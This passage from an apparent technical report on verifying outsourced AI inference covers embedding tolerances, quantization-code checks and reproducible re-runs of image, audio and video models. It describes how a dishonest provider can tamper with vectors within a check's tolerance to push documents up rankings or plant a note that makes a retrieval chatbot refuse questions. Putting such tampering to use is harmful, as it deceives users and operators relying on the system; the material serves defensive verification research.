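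Rankings are easy to change because documents often score almost equally. Across SQuAD and four other collections, the median lead was between 2.1° and 7.4°, depending on the collection and the model. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) independently describes a related problem. When a search engine computes scores with few bits, slightly different scores can become equal, and the ranking then depends on how the software breaks ties. In BF16, scores of 0.801 and 0.802 both become 0.80078. The paper proposes computing only the final scores with more bits, which adds little overhead.

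The tolerance in the table's first row is meant to represent the rounding differences between x86 and ARM processors. It exposed between 0% and 5.5% of queries across the five collections. Most of the exposed queries in the worst collection had two identical documents in the top two places, so swapping them would do no harm. Without such duplicates, the highest figure was 1.2%.

Even these figures are probably too high. The entries of the x86 and ARM vectors limit the angle to 0.0002°, far below the 0.04° calculated from the reported cosine, 0.99999976. That cosine is exactly four FP32 steps below 1, so the excess probably comes from rounding in the calculation of the cosine itself. For BGE-M3, whose entries differed by up to 0.00001 between a GPU and an ordinary processor, the angle would be at most 0.02°. FP32 can't represent the cosine of any angle between zero and about 0.02°, so a verifier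 that needs a tight limit should calculate the angle from the difference between the vectors instead. For vectors of length 1, the angle is 2 arcsin(‖*a* − *b*‖ / 2), the formula that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used to double-check their margins.

The last row gives the tolerance a verifier would need if one side ran MiniLM in 8-bit arithmetic and the other in FP32. The researchers set it at 25° so that about 99.9% of the correct 8-bit vectors would pass. That is wider than almost every lead, and it left 98–100% of queries exposed in all five collections.

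This figure comes from one model and one piece of software. Applying it to BGE-M3 shows how such a wide tolerance would affect that model, but doesn't establish what tolerance the model needs. The software also sets its 8-bit scale from all the texts in a batch, so one text can affect another's vector. Changing the batch size from 32 to 64 altered some vector entries by up to 0.03.

### Compressed indexes

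Large search engines often store vectors in compressed form, which creates a similar problem. Scalar quantization rounds each number in the vector to one of 256 levels for 8 bits (SQ8) or 16 levels for 4 bits (SQ4). Product quantization (PQ) splits the vector into short pieces and stores, for each piece, the index of the most similar entry in a codebook. Binary storage keeps only the sign of each number.

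A verifier that compares stored vectors with freshly computed ones must allow for compression error. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance at the largest error in correctly compressed vectors and applied the margin law to their five collections and two models.

| Storage | Bits per entry | Largest correct error | Exposed queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| SQ8 | 8 | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
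| SQ4 | 4 | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| PQ | 1 | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 1 | 41–47° | 100% |

They also attacked a PQ index of 57,638 financial documents, built with FAISS, a widely used search library. For each of 60 queries, they took an irrelevant document ranked between 11th and 60th and changed its stored codes to raise its score, while keeping the altered vector within the tolerance. All 60 altered vectors passed the check, and the chosen document reached first place for 25% of the queries.

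The 25% share is much lower than the 100% in the table, partly because moving a particular document up from far down the list is harder than promoting the runner-up. The attacker also had to use vectors that the codebook can express, and searched for good ones with a simple step-by-step method. A better search might succeed more often, so this figure is a lower limit for this index.

### What happens to the answers

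To see whether such tampering affects a chatbot, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran one on a Raspberry Pi using the language model Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it 100 questions that its documents could answer, and it read the three best-matching passages before answering each one. They added a note to the collection claiming that the requested information was not there. For each question, they moved the note's vector as far towards the query as the tolerance allowed.

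| Check on the vectors | Note among the three passages | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| Tolerance 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Tolerance 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% |

With the wide tolerance, the attack nearly halved the share of correct answers, mostly by making the chatbot refuse to answer. The narrow tolerance stopped almost all of the attack, even though the margin law predicts 17–25% exposure at that tolerance. A general note about missing information is much further from the query than a competing passage, so a shift of 2.56° is rarely enough to get it retrieved. The margin law therefore overstates the risk from a fixed, off-topic text, but it describes the risk from a similar document, such as an outdated version of the right one.

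The experiment used one language model and one collection, and applied MiniLM's 8-bit tolerance to BGE-M3 vectors. It therefore shows that a 25° tolerance can do real damage, but not that any operator has chosen that tolerance.

### Computing the vectors again and using those

Random checks would probably miss a single altered vector, which may be all the provider needs. The verifier therefore has to recompute every vector, and it can then discard the provider's vectors and search with its own. This way, the provider's vectors can't affect the results, and there is no tolerance to exploit.

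The time needed to recompute vectors for checking depends on the model and the machine. A Raspberry Pi took 72.9 seconds to embed 1,745 short texts with MiniLM in FP32, and 41.6 seconds in 8-bit arithmetic. An Apple M2 laptop embedded all 57,638 financial documents with MiniLM in 277 seconds on its CPU and 106 seconds on its GPU. When the Raspberry Pi was also generating text, checking eight vectors a second on the same processor slowed the language model by 23–31%.

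This remedy suits a device that received its vectors in a package. It makes less sense for a customer who bought embeddings to avoid computing them. It also repairs a tampered package without revealing that the provider cheated. To detect tampering, the verifier still has to compare the two sets of vectors.

### Exact comparison

If the provider and verifier can produce bit-identical vectors, the verifier can require an exact match, which leaves no error tolerance for the provider to exploit. None of the setups that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested on ordinary processors and GPUs allowed this, because their vectors changed with the batch or the type of processor. But Suzuki's results suggest that a provider and verifier with the same GPU model and software could compare vectors exactly if both embed one text at a time.

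Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, tested a cheaper option, the Hailo-8L, attached to a Raspberry Pi. The Hailo-8L is a neural processing unit (NPU), a small chip built to run AI models, and it computes in 8-bit integers. It produced identical embeddings of 256 texts over five repetitions, at batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32, and after a restart of the program.

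The chip also greatly reduced the overhead of checking. Verifying eight vectors a second slowed the language model by 1.3%, and embedding all 1,745 texts took 3.4 seconds.

The Hailo's vectors are quite far from the FP32 ones, with a median cosine of 0.917, or about 23.5°. This hardly affected search quality. The correct passage was among the top three for 85% of questions, compared with 87% in FP32. But a verifier that used the chip to check FP32 vectors would need a cosine tolerance of 0.784, or about 38°, which exposed essentially all queries in all five collections. Using that tolerance in the chatbot experiment reduced correct answers from 75% to 35%. The chip is therefore useful for exact comparison, but a poor choice for comparison with a tolerance.

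All of these results come from one board, one Hailo chip and one embedding model. A provider would normally compute its vectors on a different chip from the verifier's, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis didn't test whether a second Hailo-8L gives the same bits. The evidence so far supports only a narrower use, in which a device computes its own vectors, stores their digests and later checks its copy of the vectors against them. This can detect changes to the stored index, but it doesn't test a provider's vectors.

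Results for another type of model suggest that separate devices can produce identical outputs. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) ran a small image classifier on four ARM computers with three types of processor core. With the default software, all 1,000 outputs were identical across the machines, both in FP32 and in 8-bit integers. Switching to another set of kernels on one machine changed every FP32 output. In these tests, the outputs depended more on the software than on the processor. The section on bit-identical re-runs covers whether integer arithmetic can make larger models reproducible.

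The signed package must specify everything that could change the bits, including the compiled model, the chip's software and how the program splits long texts. If the vectors don't match, the proposed first step is to check these details. If the details differ, the vectors come from different computations, and comparing them can't reveal tampering. If they agree, the device keeps the affected text out of the index while somebody investigates. It shouldn't fall back on a tolerance, because one wide enough for this chip would let nearly any attack through. The researchers haven't tested this procedure as a whole.

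### Comparing quantization codes

For compressed indexes, a verifier can often get exact agreement without identical hardware. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose comparing the stored codes instead of the vectors. The verifier embeds the text, compresses the resulting vector with the same codebook as the provider, and checks whether the codes match. A rounding difference of 10^−7 rarely changes a code, because each code covers a much wider range of values.

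Occasionally, the verifier and an honest provider compute nearly equal values that round to different codes. Suppose code 12 stands for 0.012 and code 13 for 0.013, so the boundary between them is 0.0125. If the verifier computes 0.0124999, its code is 12, but an honest provider's machine could easily have computed 0.0125001 and stored 13. The verifier therefore treats an entry as ambiguous, and accepts either code, if its own value lies within a small guard width of a boundary. If it had computed 0.0122, it would reject code 13.

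The verifier must use its own values to decide which entries are ambiguous. If it relied on the provider's values, a dishonest provider could report values near a boundary and choose whichever code helped it. After accepting a vector, the verifier also overwrites the ambiguous codes with its own, so the provider's choice has no effect on later searches.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this between a desktop's GPU and CPU, between the two processors in an Apple M2, and between the desktop and a Raspberry Pi. With SQ8 and no guard width, about 99% of correct MiniLM vectors and 91% of correct BGE-M3 vectors passed. Guard widths of 3 × 10^−7 for MiniLM and 3 × 10^−6 for BGE-M3 were enough to accept every correct vector in the samples. Even without the overwriting step, the remaining freedom left no MiniLM queries and at most 0.16% of BGE-M3 queries exposed. In the FAISS experiment, the method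 caught all 60 altered vectors.

Coarser codes make this check easier but make a tolerance on the angle useless. With PQ, at least 99.995% of correct vectors matched with no guard width, because small rounding differences almost never change the nearest codebook entry. Coarseness alone is not always enough, however. Gudur's system stores each number in steps of about 0.000015. If two machines' entries differ by 5 × 10^−8 on average, about 0.3% of entries would still round differently, and roughly 70% of 384-entry vectors would contain at least one mismatch, so an honest provider would often fail the check without a rule for ambiguous entries.

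The method still requires the verifier to embed every text and to get the codebook from a source it trusts. A provider that controls the codebook could change what the codes mean. The guard widths were measured on particular machines and texts, so other machines need their own measurements. All the tests compared FP32 runs, and an 8-bit run on one side would shift the values far more than these guard widths allow. The evidence comes from a single group at securagen.ai, a company that develops commercial software in this area and funded *Signed but Steerable*. The group has released its code and data, so others can repeat the tests.

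Correct codes don't guarantee correct search results. Many engines speed up searches with a graph that links nearby documents, and the links aren't determined by the texts alone, so comparing codes doesn't verify the links. The search program can also differ between machines. *MonaVec* (2026) tested a small search program by loading the same index of 45,000 news articles on an x86 and an ARM computer. At first, only 53% of 1,000 queries returned the same ten articles on both, because of an optimized ARM kernel for 4-bit codes. After a plain version replaced that kernel, both machines returned the same ten articles for every query, and in the same order for 99.9% of them.

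## Re-running an image, audio or video model

An embedding model runs once for each input, while a diffusion model, the usual kind of image model, runs its network dozens of times, and each run starts from the previous result. The verifier therefore has more settings to reproduce, and a small numerical difference can grow over more steps.

### From the seed to the finished file

Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, describe how a diffusion model makes a picture in a few lines, slightly simplified here:

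```
noise   = generator(seed)
z_T     = noise
z_0     = denoise(z_T, prompt)
picture = decode(z_0)
```

*T* is the number of steps, which is 50 for the lighthouse picture. The generator turns the seed 81724 into an array of random numbers, which becomes the first latent, z_50. The network removes some noise at each step until it reaches z_0, and the decoder turns z_0 into pixels.

The starting noise depends on the random number generator as well as the seed. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to the image-generation library Diffusers, warns that GPUs and CPUs use different generators. A verifier that draws the noise on a GPU when the original run used a CPU, or the reverse, will get a different image. The guide recommends drawing the noise on the CPU and moving it to the GPU, which usually adds very little time. The record should include the generator and the device.

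A generator also advances each time a program uses it. If a provider sets the seed once and serves 1,000 customers from the same generator, the seed alone reproduces only the first picture. To reproduce the last one, the verifier would have to repeat all the earlier draws in order. A provider can avoid this by starting a new generator for each job.

Two different seeds can give the same noise. Mächtle and colleagues found that PyTorch's CPU generator uses only the lowest 32 bits of a seed, so 81724 and 4295049020, which is 2^32 higher, produce identical pictures. This doesn't affect a re-run, but it means that at most 32 bits of a customer's random number can influence the picture. An attacker can also try all 32-bit seeds. The team's program recovered about 95% of the seeds behind pictures on the sharing site CivitAI, taking 140 minutes for each, so a provider that publishes a picture can't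 rely on the seed staying secret.

The prompt goes through a text encoder, a separate network that turns it into vectors. The record must include this encoder's weights and number format too, because a quantized encoder would give the image network slightly different vectors.

Most programs then use guidance to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step they run the network once with the prompt and once without it, or with a "negative prompt" that lists things to avoid. If *c* and *u* are the two resulting estimates of the noise, the program uses

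*u* + *ω*(*c* − *u*),

where *ω* is the guidance scale. The verifier needs *ω* and the negative prompt, since changing either can visibly change the picture.

Guidance also magnifies rounding errors. The formula is the same as *ωc* − (*ω* − 1)*u*, so if *c* and *u* have independent errors of equal size, the result has an error √(*ω*² + (*ω* − 1)²) times as large. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used *ω* = 7.5 for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which would make the error almost ten times as large. The real factor may be smaller, because the two runs share a latent and their errors may partly cancel.

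The sampler is the rule that computes the next latent from the current one and the noise estimate. The record has to include the sampler's name and version, the number of steps and the noise level it uses at each step. Some samplers are deterministic. With DDIM, a common one, the seed only selects the starting latent, as *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) explains.

Other samplers add fresh noise at every step:

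x_(t−1) = f(x_t, prompt, t) + σ_t · n_t,

where n_t is a new random array and σ_t sets its strength. The verifier must reproduce every one of these arrays. If they all come from one running generator, a single extra draw shifts all the later noise. Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, avoid this by deriving each array from a base seed and the step number. They use a verifiable random function, which lets the provider prove that it computed each array correctly. The verifier can then obtain the noise for step 30 without drawing the noise for the earlier steps.

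Fresh noise doesn't by itself make two honest runs diverge, because both runs add the same n_t. Apart from rounding, the noise cancels when the verifier subtracts one latent from the other.

The decoder has its own weights and often its own number format. Conde and colleagues ran SDXL's denoising network in FP16 but its decoder at a higher precision, so a record that lists only "16-bit" would be incomplete. Some programs save memory by decoding a large picture in overlapping tiles and blending the edges. A verifier that decodes the same picture in one piece gets slightly different pixels, especially along the seams.

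Finally, the program rounds the pixel values to whole numbers and saves a file. A lossy format such as JPEG changes the pixels again, in a way that depends on the encoder and its quality setting. This is another reason to commit to the raw pixels as well as the file.

### How a small difference shrinks or grows

Suppose the provider's and verifier's latents differ slightly before a denoising step. The step multiplies that difference by some factor and adds a new rounding error. If the factor is 1.1 at every step, a difference introduced in the first of 50 steps grows about 107-fold by the end, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 1/175 of its original size.

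*Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025) analysed this factor for DDIM. Its largest possible value was consistently above 1, which suggests that errors tend to grow exponentially. But that value is for the worst direction in which a latent can change, and rounding errors may not change the latent in that direction.

*Stochastic Diversity Windows* (2026) points out that later steps can also weaken or reshape a disturbance. *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) compared disturbances that were equal in size by a statistical measure and found that their effects on the output depended on the stage at which they occurred and on their direction. A verifier therefore can't calculate the final difference from the size of an early disturbance.

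Conde and colleagues measured the combined effect in finished pictures. They gave six image models the same prompts and seeds and compared pictures generated alone with pictures generated in a batch. For five of the models, they also compared two types of NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000 and the newer RTX 6000 Ada. The table gives LPIPS scores, which measure how different two pictures look and are 0 for identical pictures.

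| Model | Format | Alone or in a batch | A6000 or 6000 Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | FP16 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | BF16 | 0.062–0.069 | 0.019 |
| HiDream-O1 | BF16 | 0 | 0.050 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | BF16 | about 0 | 0.139 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | BF16 | 0.35–0.38 | 0.36–0.38 |

For scale, a picture of diagonal stripes that turned into a crosshatch pattern scored 0.388. An honest mismatch can therefore be plainly visible, though most of the altered pictures were as good as the originals. Some were worse, such as a scoreboard from Qwen-Image-2.1 whose digits were correct when the model generated it alone and corrupted when the model generated it in a batch.

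A model that is stable across batch sizes may not be stable across GPU types, and vice versa. Batching left HiDream-O1's pictures bit-for-bit identical and barely affected FLUX 3 Klein's, but both models' pictures changed noticeably between GPU types. A provider that measures its honest spread by varying only the batch size would badly underestimate it for these two models. The batch figures for both models come from a third GPU, the H100, and HiDream-O1's GPU comparison used a newer version of the software, so the batch and GPU results aren't perfectly matched. Differences in kernel selection may also account for part of the apparent hardware effect.

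The number format also affects the spread, though fewer bits don't always increase it. HiDream-O1's outputs stayed bit-identical under batching when its weights were 8-bit integers. In FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, batching changed every picture, with an average LPIPS of 0.176. Conde and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the integer version converts its weights back and computes in BF16, while the FP8 version changes the arithmetic itself.

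FP8 can also make a picture depend on other customers' requests. In Qwen-Image-2.1's FP8 version, the first operation affected by batching used a scaling factor shared by the whole batch. A verifier might need the other prompts to reproduce that factor exactly, and the provider may have no right to reveal them. In most of the diffusion tests, a prompt gave the same picture in any batch of the same size, whatever the other prompts were, so a verifier could fill the rest of the batch with dummy prompts. But in one SDXL run, 197 of 3,150 pairs of pictures with the same prompt differed between batches.

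Running every job alone avoids the problem but takes longer. Emu3.5, the sixth model, took 431 seconds to make ten pictures one at a time and 128 seconds to make them in batches.

Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro-7B generate a picture as a sequence of tokens instead of using diffusion, and they had the largest batch effects in the study. When the researchers ran one normalization step from Janus separately, changing the batch size altered only 11 of 8,192 numbers at one of 62 positions, by at most 0.001. In the complete model, it changed all 100 pictures. This is probably because one changed token alters the context for every later token, while a diffusion model updates the whole latent at once and may smooth out small errors. The researchers call this a hypothesis because they traced only a few runs in detail.

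### Does an identical run repeat itself?

Conde and colleagues also repeated runs without changing anything. In every format for which they report a repeat, all six models produced bit-identical images, both alone and in batches. For at least the SDXL and Qwen GPU comparisons, they hadn't turned on the deterministic mode of NVIDIA's library for convolutions, an operation that many image models use heavily.

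Other groups have had worse results. Kim, Isozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reproducibility and Consensus*, report that Stable Diffusion produced different bits for the same prompt and seed even on one machine. In *Image Watermarking with Memory Across Reissuance*, Li, Nian and colleagues (2026) put six original pictures through chains of edits twice, using Qwen Image Edit, a model that alters a picture according to written instructions. Of the 240 outputs, 91 changed at the bit level, and the changes altered 36 of 570 decisions by their watermark detector.

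Every divergence began at a Qwen Image Edit step, so that model was where repeatability failed in this setup. Its failure rate isn't necessarily 38% (91 changes in 240 outputs), because the 240 outputs appear to include edits by other models, and a later edit can inherit a changed picture from an earlier one.

The researchers didn't establish the cause. One possibility is automatic kernel selection, which can pick a different kernel from one run to the next when the measured times fluctuate. Diffusers has a function that turns off both this selection and TF32 arithmetic, and makes NVIDIA's matrix library use a single fixed workspace size. Hugging Face still doesn't guarantee that the same seed will give identical results. According to PyTorch's documentation, deterministic operations are also often slower.

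The verifier can't just turn these settings on for its own run. Li and colleagues left them off because deterministic kernels would have changed the numbers. If the provider used the ordinary kernels, a re-run with deterministic ones may produce the same picture every time and still not match the committed one. The record should therefore state which settings were on, and a provider should run a few jobs twice before promising that they are repeatable.

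### Replay from committed latents

A provider can limit the growth of errors by committing to the latent after every step. To check step 30, for example, the verifier loads the provider's latent from after step 29, runs one step, and compares the result with the provider's latent from after step 30. The next check starts from the provider's numbers, so the verifier's rounding errors don't carry over.

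This can help a great deal. Suppose each step adds an error of size *e* and multiplies the existing error by 1.1. After 50 steps, a full re-run could be off by

*e*(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1^49) ≈ 1,164*e*,

while a check of one step is off by only *e*.

The verifier can also re-run the steps in parallel, because it already has the starting point of each one. Fifty GPUs could check 50 steps in roughly the time one step takes, plus the time to load the model, although the total computation stays the same. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a similar structure to prove the layers of a language model separately. It hashes the values at each boundary between layers into a chain, which takes less than a millisecond per layer, and then computes the much slower proofs in parallel.

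For a 512 by 512 picture, Stable Diffusion's latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 32 KiB, so saving the latent at each of 50 steps takes about 1.6 MB, roughly twice the size of the raw picture. If the sampler keeps its latents in 32 bits, the provider must save them in 32 bits too, which doubles the total. Rounding them to 16 bits would give the verifier a slightly different starting point than the provider had.

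The provider could store only the 50 digests, about 1.6 kB, and regenerate the latents if a verifier asks for them. This works if repeated runs give bit-identical results, as they did for Conde and colleagues. With a setup like the one that ran Qwen Image Edit, an honest provider might be unable to regenerate latents that match its own digests.

Restarting a run sometimes requires more than a single latent. Some samplers combine the current noise estimate with estimates from earlier steps, so the provider has to save those earlier estimates too. If the sampler adds fresh noise at a step, the verifier also needs the random array used for that step.

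A verifier must check that the first latent matches the noise from the seed and that the last latent decodes to the delivered picture. Decoding takes little time compared with dozens of denoising steps, according to *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026), so a verifier can check it for every job. The decoder check is weak on its own, because a provider could take a picture from another model and search for a latent that decodes to nearly the same pixels. For models that generate a picture in a single step, decoding takes a larger share of the time, and there are no intermediate latents to commit to.

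Checking steps separately also lets a dishonest provider change each latent by slightly less than the tolerance, always in a direction that later steps amplify. With the growth factor above, 50 such changes could move the final latent by up to 1,164 times the tolerance for one step, so that tolerance has to be far narrower than one for a full re-run. An honest provider's errors should also be much smaller over one step, but how much smaller has to be measured. The case for step-by-step replay of diffusion models, including the storage figures, is derived from how samplers work, not from experiments.

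### Audio

Many speech models work like language models in that they generate a sequence of codes, each standing for a short piece of sound. A decoder then turns the codes into a waveform. As for text, the verifier needs the sampling settings and the seed. It also needs the exact recording of any voice the model is meant to imitate, and the rules that turn written text into spoken words. If one side reads "Dr" as "doctor" and the other as "drive", the audio will differ even if the model and its arithmetic are identical on both sides.

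Conde and colleagues tested no audio models, but Janus-Pro-7B is a close parallel because it generates each picture as 576 tokens. A speech model that generates 50 codes a second would produce that many in 11.5 seconds. Every Janus picture changed between GPU types, so an ordinary re-run of a short speech clip could easily diverge too. How often this would happen depends on how often two codes nearly tie, which can't be inferred from results for pictures.

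Many audio tokenizers use several codes for each moment of sound, with each one correcting the error left by the previous ones. If rounding changes the first code, the rest have a different error to correct. The provider should therefore commit to all the codes in the order the model generated them, so that the verifier can score them like text tokens.

The waveform decoder is a separate source of differences. It produces continuous values, which the program usually rounds to 16 bits, or 65,536 levels, compared with 256 for each colour in a picture. In the earlier example, rounding differences shifted every pixel value by a thousandth of a level and changed about one value in a thousand. The same relative shift in 16-bit sound is about a quarter of a level, so about a quarter of the samples would change. In a ten-second mono recording at 24,000 samples a second, more than 60,000 samples would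 each be off by one level. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that a digest of the waveform would rarely match if the decoder's arithmetic differed at all.

Some decoders use random numbers themselves. A diffusion decoder starts from noise and needs its own seed. Audio programs may also add dither, a very quiet random noise that hides the effects of rounding to 16 bits. If the provider doesn't record the seed for the dither, the verifier can't reproduce the final samples even from identical decoder output. The provider should also record any changes to the volume or sampling rate.

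Streaming complicates both the re-run and the commitment, because a live voice service sends the beginning of a reply before the model has generated the end. The decoder works on short chunks, and the sound near a boundary can depend on how much of the next chunk was available. A busy server may produce longer chunks, or a user may interrupt, so the verifier has to use the same boundaries as the original run. In a conversation, it also needs to know which parts of the user's speech had arrived when the model began each part of its reply.

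The provider can't commit to the whole recording before delivering any of it. It could instead commit to the model, seed and settings at the start, and then publish a running digest with each chunk:

c_k = H(c_(k−1) ‖ chunk_k).

Each digest depends on all the earlier chunks, so the provider can't replace the opening of a reply without changing every digest after it. This fixes the order and content of the stream, but the provider must also log the chunk boundaries and arrival times so the verifier can repeat the run.

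Music and sound-effect models often use diffusion on a latent of the whole clip. The requirements for re-running image models also apply here, with the waveform decoder in place of the picture decoder.

### Video

A video diffusion model usually denoises many frames together so that objects keep their shape as they move. Its attention layers connect the frames by letting each part of the latent draw on the others, so a rounding difference in one frame can affect every other frame within the same step. Some models make long videos in sections, starting each section from the end of the previous one. A difference can then grow from section to section as well as from step to step, unless the provider commits to the frames at each join.

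Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DecoupAttn* that the computation for attention grows with the square of the video's length. They tested a shortcut for attention on ten video models, including HunyuanVideo with 50 steps. To measure the shortcut's effect on the final latent, they subtract the error that appears between repeated runs of ordinary attention, which allows for the possibility that the same attention program gives different results when run again. This error is specific to their setup, so a provider would have to measure its own.

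Because generating a video takes a lot of memory and computation, providers often split one job across several GPUs. They may give each GPU some of the frames, part of each layer, or one of the two guidance runs. Splitting a sum between GPUs changes the order in which its terms are added. Separating the guidance runs doesn't split any sums, but it can reduce the batch size from two to one, which may cause the software to choose a different kernel. The record must therefore include the number of GPUs and how the program divides the work among them. If the decoder processes the frames in groups, the record must also include how it divides them.

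Caching causes a different problem because it deliberately skips some of the computation. Neighbouring denoising steps are often similar, so a program can reuse results from one step in the next. *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models* includes such cached models in its analysis of exponential error growth. A verifier that computes every step in full may therefore get an output far from that of an honest provider that used a cache.

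To repeat the run, the verifier must use the same cache in the same way. If the program decides during the run whether to skip a step, a value close to the threshold can lead the provider's machine to skip the step and the verifier's to compute it. The provider should record which steps it skipped, and the agreement should limit how many it may skip. Otherwise, a provider could run very few steps and attribute the missing ones to caching.

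Caching also makes replay from latents harder. *DecoupAttn* groups similar data at an early step, keeps the centres of the groups, and assigns every item to its nearest centre at each later step. A verifier that starts at step 30 therefore needs these centres as well as the latent. Different machines may also assign an item to different groups if it is almost equally close to two centres, as they may with a near-tie between experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The method follows a plan that the researchers prepare beforehand from sample videos, so the record would need a digest of that plan too.

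The latents of a video also take far more storage. For example, a model might compress a five-second clip of 81 frames at 832 by 480 pixels to 21 latent frames of 104 by 60 positions, with 16 numbers at each position. That is about 2.1 million numbers per latent, or 4.2 MB at 16 bits. Storing one latent for each of 50 steps takes 210 MB, compared with 97 MB for the raw video. Keeping every tenth latent reduces this to 21 MB, but each check then covers ten steps.

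A full re-run takes about as much computation as making the video. If the provider has committed to the latents, the verifier can check a random selection of steps instead. If the provider faked 25 of 50 steps, checking five different steps would have a 97.5% chance of including at least one fake, for about a tenth of the computation of a full re-run. If it faked only one step, the same check would find it 10% of the time. Both figures assume that the comparison exposes every faked step. This is hardest when neighbouring latents are nearly the same, which is also when skipping a step is most tempting for the provider.

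## Comparing a regenerated image, recording or video with the committed one

Suppose each of the 3.1 million values in a 1,024 by 1,024 colour picture has a one-in-a-million chance of rounding differently in an honest re-run, independently of the others. The two pictures then match exactly with probability 0.999999^3,145,728, or about 4%. A verifier that compared digests would therefore reject about 96% of correct pictures because of differences too small to see.

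The provider still needs an exact digest for the commitment. *PP-Mark* (2026), a watermarking scheme for generated pictures, hashes the pixels with SHA-256 because a hash that tolerates small changes could give two different pictures the same identifier.

### Measuring the distance between two pictures

The lighthouse record uses the simplest measure, the average difference per colour value, with a limit of 2 levels out of 255. A common alternative squares the differences before averaging them. If MSE is this mean squared difference, the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is

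PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

and a higher value means a closer match. If every value is off by one level, the PSNR is 48.1 dB.

Neither measure depends on where the errors are. Brightening the whole lighthouse picture by 4 levels, which few people would notice, gives a PSNR of 36.1 dB and fails because it exceeds the 2-level limit. Changing a 32-by-32-pixel square by 100 levels could erase the lamp at the top of the tower, but the picture would still pass, with an average difference of only 0.1 levels and a PSNR of 38.2 dB.

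The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the pictures in small windows. For two matching windows *x* and *y*, it combines their mean brightness μ, their variance σ² and their covariance σ_xy:

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Identical windows score 1. Brightening the picture hardly lowers the score, because the pattern in each window stays the same. But the final score is an average over all the windows, so one missing lamp barely affects it. Many programs also convert the pictures to greyscale first and can miss a change of colour.

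LPIPS, the learned measure from the previous section, passes both pictures through a network trained to recognize objects and adds up the weighted differences between the network's internal values. The weights come from people's judgements of which pictures look alike. LPIPS is better than PSNR at ignoring a slight shift in fine texture, such as gravel. Because LPIPS is a neural network, the agreement must name the exact version and weights. Conde and colleagues computed some of their LPIPS scores on a CPU and others in a separate GPU program, using byte-identical weights in both.

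Honest runs can produce pictures that differ greatly on all of these measures. In one of Conde and colleagues' comparisons, a model generated 100 pictures in BF16, each once alone and once in a batch. No pair was identical, and the average difference was 34.6 levels. Even the closest pair differed by 2.03 levels, so the lighthouse limit would have rejected all 100. SSIM averaged 0.60, and the worst pair scored 0.008. A tolerance wide enough for that pair would accept almost anything. Since an identical run repeats exactly, recording the batch would help far more here than looking for a better measure.

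The verifier can also compare latents, using Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. This leaves out the decoder's rounding errors, but the result is hard to interpret, because the decoder may turn only some small changes in a latent into visible faults.

If the provider committed only to pixels, the verifier has to run the picture through the model's encoder, which doesn't return exactly the original latent. *Dual-Guard* (2026), a system for finding altered parts of watermarked pictures, handles this by encoding each picture once when the owner issues it and storing the result, about 64 KB, as the reference. It later encodes a suspicious copy the same way and compares the two encodings block by block. A verifier could likewise encode both the provider's picture and its own, so that the encoder's error affects both encodings.

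### Hashes that tolerate small changes

A locality-sensitive hash gives similar inputs the same short output with high probability, whereas SHA-256 gives them unrelated outputs. A standard version for vectors draws a random direction and records one bit for whether the vector points towards it or away from it. Two vectors at an angle θ get different bits with probability θ/180°. At 0.36°, the angle between BGE's BF16 and FP32 embeddings, each bit differs 0.2% of the time, and at least one bit of a 64-bit hash differs about 12% of the time.

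Perceptual hashes apply the same idea to what a picture looks like. In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested four of them, all of which start by shrinking the picture:

- The average hash converts the picture to greyscale and records which pixels are brighter than the mean.
- The difference hash records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour.
- pHash splits the greyscale picture into coarse and fine patterns, keeps the coarsest, and records which are stronger than average.
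- The colour hash records coarse colour values.

The verifier counts the positions where two hashes differ, which is their Hamming distance. For example, four pixels with brightness 40, 90, 111 and 200 have a mean of 110.25, so their average hash is 0011. If the third pixel drops to 109, the mean becomes 109.75 and the hash becomes 0001. A change of two brightness levels flips one bit because that pixel was close to the mean.

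Kim and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, each consisting of "A photo of" followed by an object. For each prompt, they generated about seven pictures with the same seed on a mix of NVIDIA GPUs and treated the most common hash as correct. The table shows how many pictures had that hash for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for versions adapted with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights.

| Hash | Original, exact match | Original, up to 2 bits off | LoRA, exact match | LoRA, up to 2 bits off |
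|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.0% | 99.8% | 80.2% | 97.7% |
| Difference | 89.1% | 99.3% | 65.5% | 92.4% |
| pHash | 92.9% | 99.7% | 76.9% | 94.1% |
| Colour | 96.8% | 99.5% | 90.6% | 98.7% |

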